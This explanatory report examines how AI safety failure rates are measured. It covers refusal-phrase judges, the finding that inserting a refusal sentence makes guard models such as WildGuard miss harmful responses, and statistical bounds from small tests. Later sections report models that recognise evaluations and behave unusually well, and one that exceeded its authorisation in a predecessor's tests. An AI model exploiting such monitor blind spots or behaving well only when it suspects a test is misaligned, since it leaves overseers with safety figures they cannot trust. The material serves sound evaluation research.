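No program can definitively determine whether a text is harmful, so a claim that a system rarely writes harmful text depends on a judge's count of failures in a test. The judge can make mistakes, and even a correct count can be a poor guide to how often the system writes harmful text when people use it.

### Scoring by refusal phrases

The simplest judge is a program that searches each response for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" and counts any match as a refusal. It takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time, but it counts a response that opens with "I cannot" as safe, whatever follows. Zhao and colleagues' tests of forced refusals had this problem.

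Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) named this pattern in *WILDGUARD*. They built a guard model called WildGuard and wrote rules for the people who labelled its test data.

| What the model does | Does it count as a refusal? |
|---|---|
| Declines outright | Yes |
| Declines and steers the user to something else | Yes |
| Does part of the request and declines the rest | Yes |
| Refuses at first, then answers ("refusal then compliance") | No |
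| Answers, with warnings | No |
| Hides the answer in a story or a role | No |

A phrase list gets "refusal then compliance" wrong, and it can also fail on answers with warnings. Rao and colleagues tested a list that included "It is illegal to", so full instructions after a warning about the law would count as a refusal. On their test data, the list had an F1 score of 66.3, compared with 92.4 for GPT-4. (F1 combines the share of real refusals that a judge finds with the share of its reported refusals that are real, and a perfect judge scores 100.)

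Under these rules, a response that gives harmful help with half of a request and declines the other half counts as a refusal. Even a perfect refusal detector therefore can't measure harm, which is why Rao and colleagues asked about harm in a separate question. The labellers found that question harder. Their agreement was 0.72 on refusals and 0.50 on harmful responses, on a scale where zero is the agreement expected by chance and one is perfect agreement.

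Researchers were still identifying refusals by matching phrases in September 2026. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) steered the activations of three models while they answered harmless requests, and counted how often an ordinary answer turned into a refusal. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of ten phrases, including "I can't". This rule would wrongly count "I can't recommend this recipe enough" and miss "I won't help with that". The method suits their purpose better than it would suit a safety claim, because models seldom apologize before answering a harmless request, and the comparison is with the same model's answers without steering. They list the phrase matching among their limitations.

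### Refusal wording can mislead a guard model

A guard model reads the whole response, so it should notice harmful text after a refusal. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine guard models from six families in *When Refusal Looks Safe*. They inserted a short refusal sentence into responses already labelled harmful, changing nothing else. Their detection failure rate is the share of all the harmful responses for which at least one of three such sentences changes the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. For comparison, they also inserted three non-refusal sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris."

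The table gives the rates for 282 harmful responses from WildGuard's test data, with the extra sentence at the start.

| Guard models | Refusal sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Three trained on the WildGuardMix or GR-Train data | 16.0–37.7% | 0.7–5.7% |
| Four whose makers have not disclosed the training data | 6.0–18.1% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Two trained on data from Aegis2 | 4.9–5.6% | 3.6–5.3% |

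WildGuard itself did worst. It recognized 190 of the 282 harmful responses when they were unchanged, but refusal wording made it miss about 106 of those 190. On a second test set, its detection failure rate was 54.8%. Larger guards generally did better than smaller ones from the same family.

Feng and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. WildGuardMix contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, none labeled "harmful", so a guard can do well in training by treating refusal wording as a sign of safety. The Aegis2 data includes 5,200 added safe responses that do more than refuse, such as by explaining a danger or offering other help. Guards trained on this data reacted barely more to refusals than to neutral sentences. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the guards differ in other ways too.

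The count of zero also needs careful interpretation, because if the training labels followed the rules in the first table, a response that refused and then complied would have been labeled as compliance. Some harmful responses in the data may therefore contain refusal wording, though evidently too few for WildGuard to learn to ignore it.

The weakness is at least partly repairable. When Feng and colleagues switched off a small share of the internal components in seven of the guards, the average detection failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. Accuracy on unchanged responses stayed about the same.

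A control that inserts refusal wording can therefore cause the judge that scores it to miss harmful responses. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 300 out of 1,000 requests. At the rates above, WildGuard would flag about 202 of them. If a developer forced a refusal sentence at the start of every response and the model then continued as before, WildGuard might flag only 89. The reported rate of harm would fall from about 20% to 9%, but the model would still give 300 harmful responses.

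This doesn't overturn the results for forced safety sentences that contain no refusal. Yang and colleagues, who used Llama-Guard-3-8B as their judge, found that the forced sentence halved R1-7B's harmful answers. Feng and colleagues found that a sentence merely mentioning safety made the same judge miss 2.1% of harmful responses, which is far too small an error to explain that drop. Tests of forced refusals are more vulnerable to this error. A tester can check for it by having the judge score each response twice, once with the inserted words and once without them.

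### What zero failures in 313 requests can show

Suppose the judge is perfect and finds no failures in 313 independent requests, the size of the StrongREJECT benchmark. If the system's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^313. The usual upper bound is the value of p that makes the chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/313) ≈ 0.0095

A system that fails on 0.95% of requests would pass the whole test one time in 20, but it would fail about 9,500 times in a million similar requests. For a test of any size, a developer can roughly estimate the failure rate at which a system would still pass one time in 20 by dividing three by the number of requests in the test.

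| Requests with no failures | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence | Failures per million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 49,000 |
| 313 | 0.95% | 9,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Jeung and colleagues' harm score of 0.0 for R1-8B came from a test of the size in the first row.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, at least 95% of tests like this one would turn up a failure. The chance that the true rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test.

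The same reasoning applies when there are some failures. With the forced safety sentence, Qwen3-8B gave one harmful answer to the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a rate of 0.3%, but the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. R1-7B gave 77 harmful answers, and the usual 95% interval for its rate is about 20% to 29%.

These figures assume that the judge detects every harmful response. A judge that detects only two-thirds of them, as WildGuard did, could flag no failures in 313 requests even if the true failure rate were 1.4%.

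They also assume that the results are independent. Suppose the 313 requests are about 31 distinct requests, each in ten wordings, and the model treats all ten wordings alike. The test then has only 31 independent results, and the bound rises from 0.95% to about 9%. Benchmarks often contain groups of related requests, so the correct bound is usually between the two.

### Requests in tests and requests in use

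The 9,500 failures are per million requests *similar to those in the test*. Like the conformal guarantees, the bound doesn't apply to requests from a different source.

The difference can make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model it released in September, includes results on difficult conversations that resemble real ones. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". It also ran these tests without the other safeguards that protect the product. If only one request in a thousand to a service is harmful, a failure rate of 0.95% on harmful requests means about ten failures per million requests overall.

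Tests that are too easy are more worrying. With the forced safety sentence, 18.4% of Qwen3-8B's answers on WildJailbreak were harmful, far above the upper confidence bound of 1.5% calculated from StrongREJECT.

A test can also be too close to the training data. Rao and colleagues report that WildGuard reduced the success rate of attacks on a model called Tulu-2 from 79.8% to 2.4% by filtering its requests and responses. But the attacks came from WildJailbreak, and Rao and colleagues had used the method behind WildJailbreak to write many of WildGuard's training examples. The filter might do much worse against other kinds of attacks. By contrast, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed set of attacks on Astra from an attacking model that had not helped write the training data.

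Testing on a random sample of real requests works well for common failures, such as refusing harmless questions, but poorly for rare harm. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a developer needs to sample about 313,000 requests to find 313 harmful ones.

### Attackers who try again

A fixed test set includes only one attempt at each attack, worded before the system answered, but a determined user can keep rewording a request.

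OpenAI's fixed set shows how this can favor a new model. Attacking models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it expects those models to score lower for that reason. The set may therefore favor Astra, which the attackers didn't target. OpenAI prints a 95% confidence interval beside each score, but the intervals cover only sampling error, not the effect of the attackers' choice of target.

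OpenAI therefore also used attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation. When an attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This test matches a persistent attacker much better, and the pass rate can only fall or stay the same as n grows.

Even with a small failure rate per attempt, the chance of at least one failure can become large over many attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of the prompt injections in one test. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. But real attempts are not independent. Every attempt may fail on some tasks, and an attacker who learns from failures may need far fewer than 1,000 attempts.

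Feng and colleagues found something similar with very small budgets. One guard they tested missed 10% of harmful responses because of a single refusal sentence. The rate rose to 22% when a miss caused by any of three sentences counted, and to 28% with six. They describe their main figure as the result for a fixed budget, not an upper limit.

### Models that recognize a test

Some models also behave differently when they recognize a test. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model recognized many tests of its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and would "generally behave unusually well after making this observation".

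Anthropic then withheld the full results of one group of tests on its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5 (Willison, 2025, reproduces the passage). Haiku had often written that it was in a test, and Anthropic expected that it had also recognized tests without writing so. The tests were many variants of three scenarios. If a model treats all the variants of a scenario alike, the tests give only three independent results, and three results without a failure still allow a failure rate as high as 63% at 95% confidence.

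The problem has continued in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, describes Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". Researchers mostly detect this awareness by reading the reasoning trace, but because the model doesn't always verbalize it, a trace that never mentions a test is only weak evidence that the model hasn't recognized one.

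OpenAI's launch of Astra is an example of how this affects a reported safety rate. OpenAI announced that in a new test with difficult or impossible tasks, Astra exceeded its authorization in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it was being evaluated, according to the news site Transformer. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran its own tests on Astra and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in them "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded it to acknowledge that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

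Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. Its measured misbehavior rate is 0.5%. In ordinary use, if it never suspects a test, the rate is 5%, ten times higher. Running a million tests would give the same misleading 0.5%, because a larger sample reduces only sampling error.

A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily behave badly elsewhere. A model that behaves well everywhere would get the same score as one that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. The published evidence comes mostly from elaborate scenarios about a model's own conduct, so recognizing a test may have less effect on how a model responds to a plain harmful request. Developers can look for this effect by comparing test results with what they find when they monitor real use.

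### An advertised rate of less than 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI product summarizes patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000". At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time. On September 18, 2024, the attorney general of Texas, Ken Paxton, announced an agreement with Pieces. According to his press release, his investigation found that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety.

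Pieces's agreement with the Texas Attorney General included no financial penalty, Healthcare Dive reported. If Pieces uses such a figure in its marketing, it must disclose what the figure means and how it was calculated. It must also tell current and future customers about any known or potentially harmful uses of its products. According to the Attorney General, Pieces also agreed to ensure that hospital staff understand how far they should rely on its products. The terms last five years but could end sooner.

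Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate. In a statement quoted in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, it said the press release misrepresented the agreement. Pieces described the agreement as an "Assurance of Voluntary Compliance" that does not mention the safety of its products. It also pointed out that the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations in summaries of hospital care. The lack of a common system does make products hard to compare, but it is also a reason to explain what "severe" means whenever the rate appears.

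The dispute ended without settling what the true rate was. The press release gives no corrected figure, and Pieces admitted nothing.

Pieces told Healthcare Dive that it selects summaries at random, a second AI flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews those. Random selection is a strength because the summaries come from actual use. But the physician sees only the summaries the AI flags, so errors the AI misses aren't counted.

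A claim that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe hallucination needs a very large sample. Even if a perfect reviewer found none, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 independent summaries to support the claim at 95% confidence. If the AI checking the summaries caught only half of the severe errors, Pieces would have needed about 600,000.
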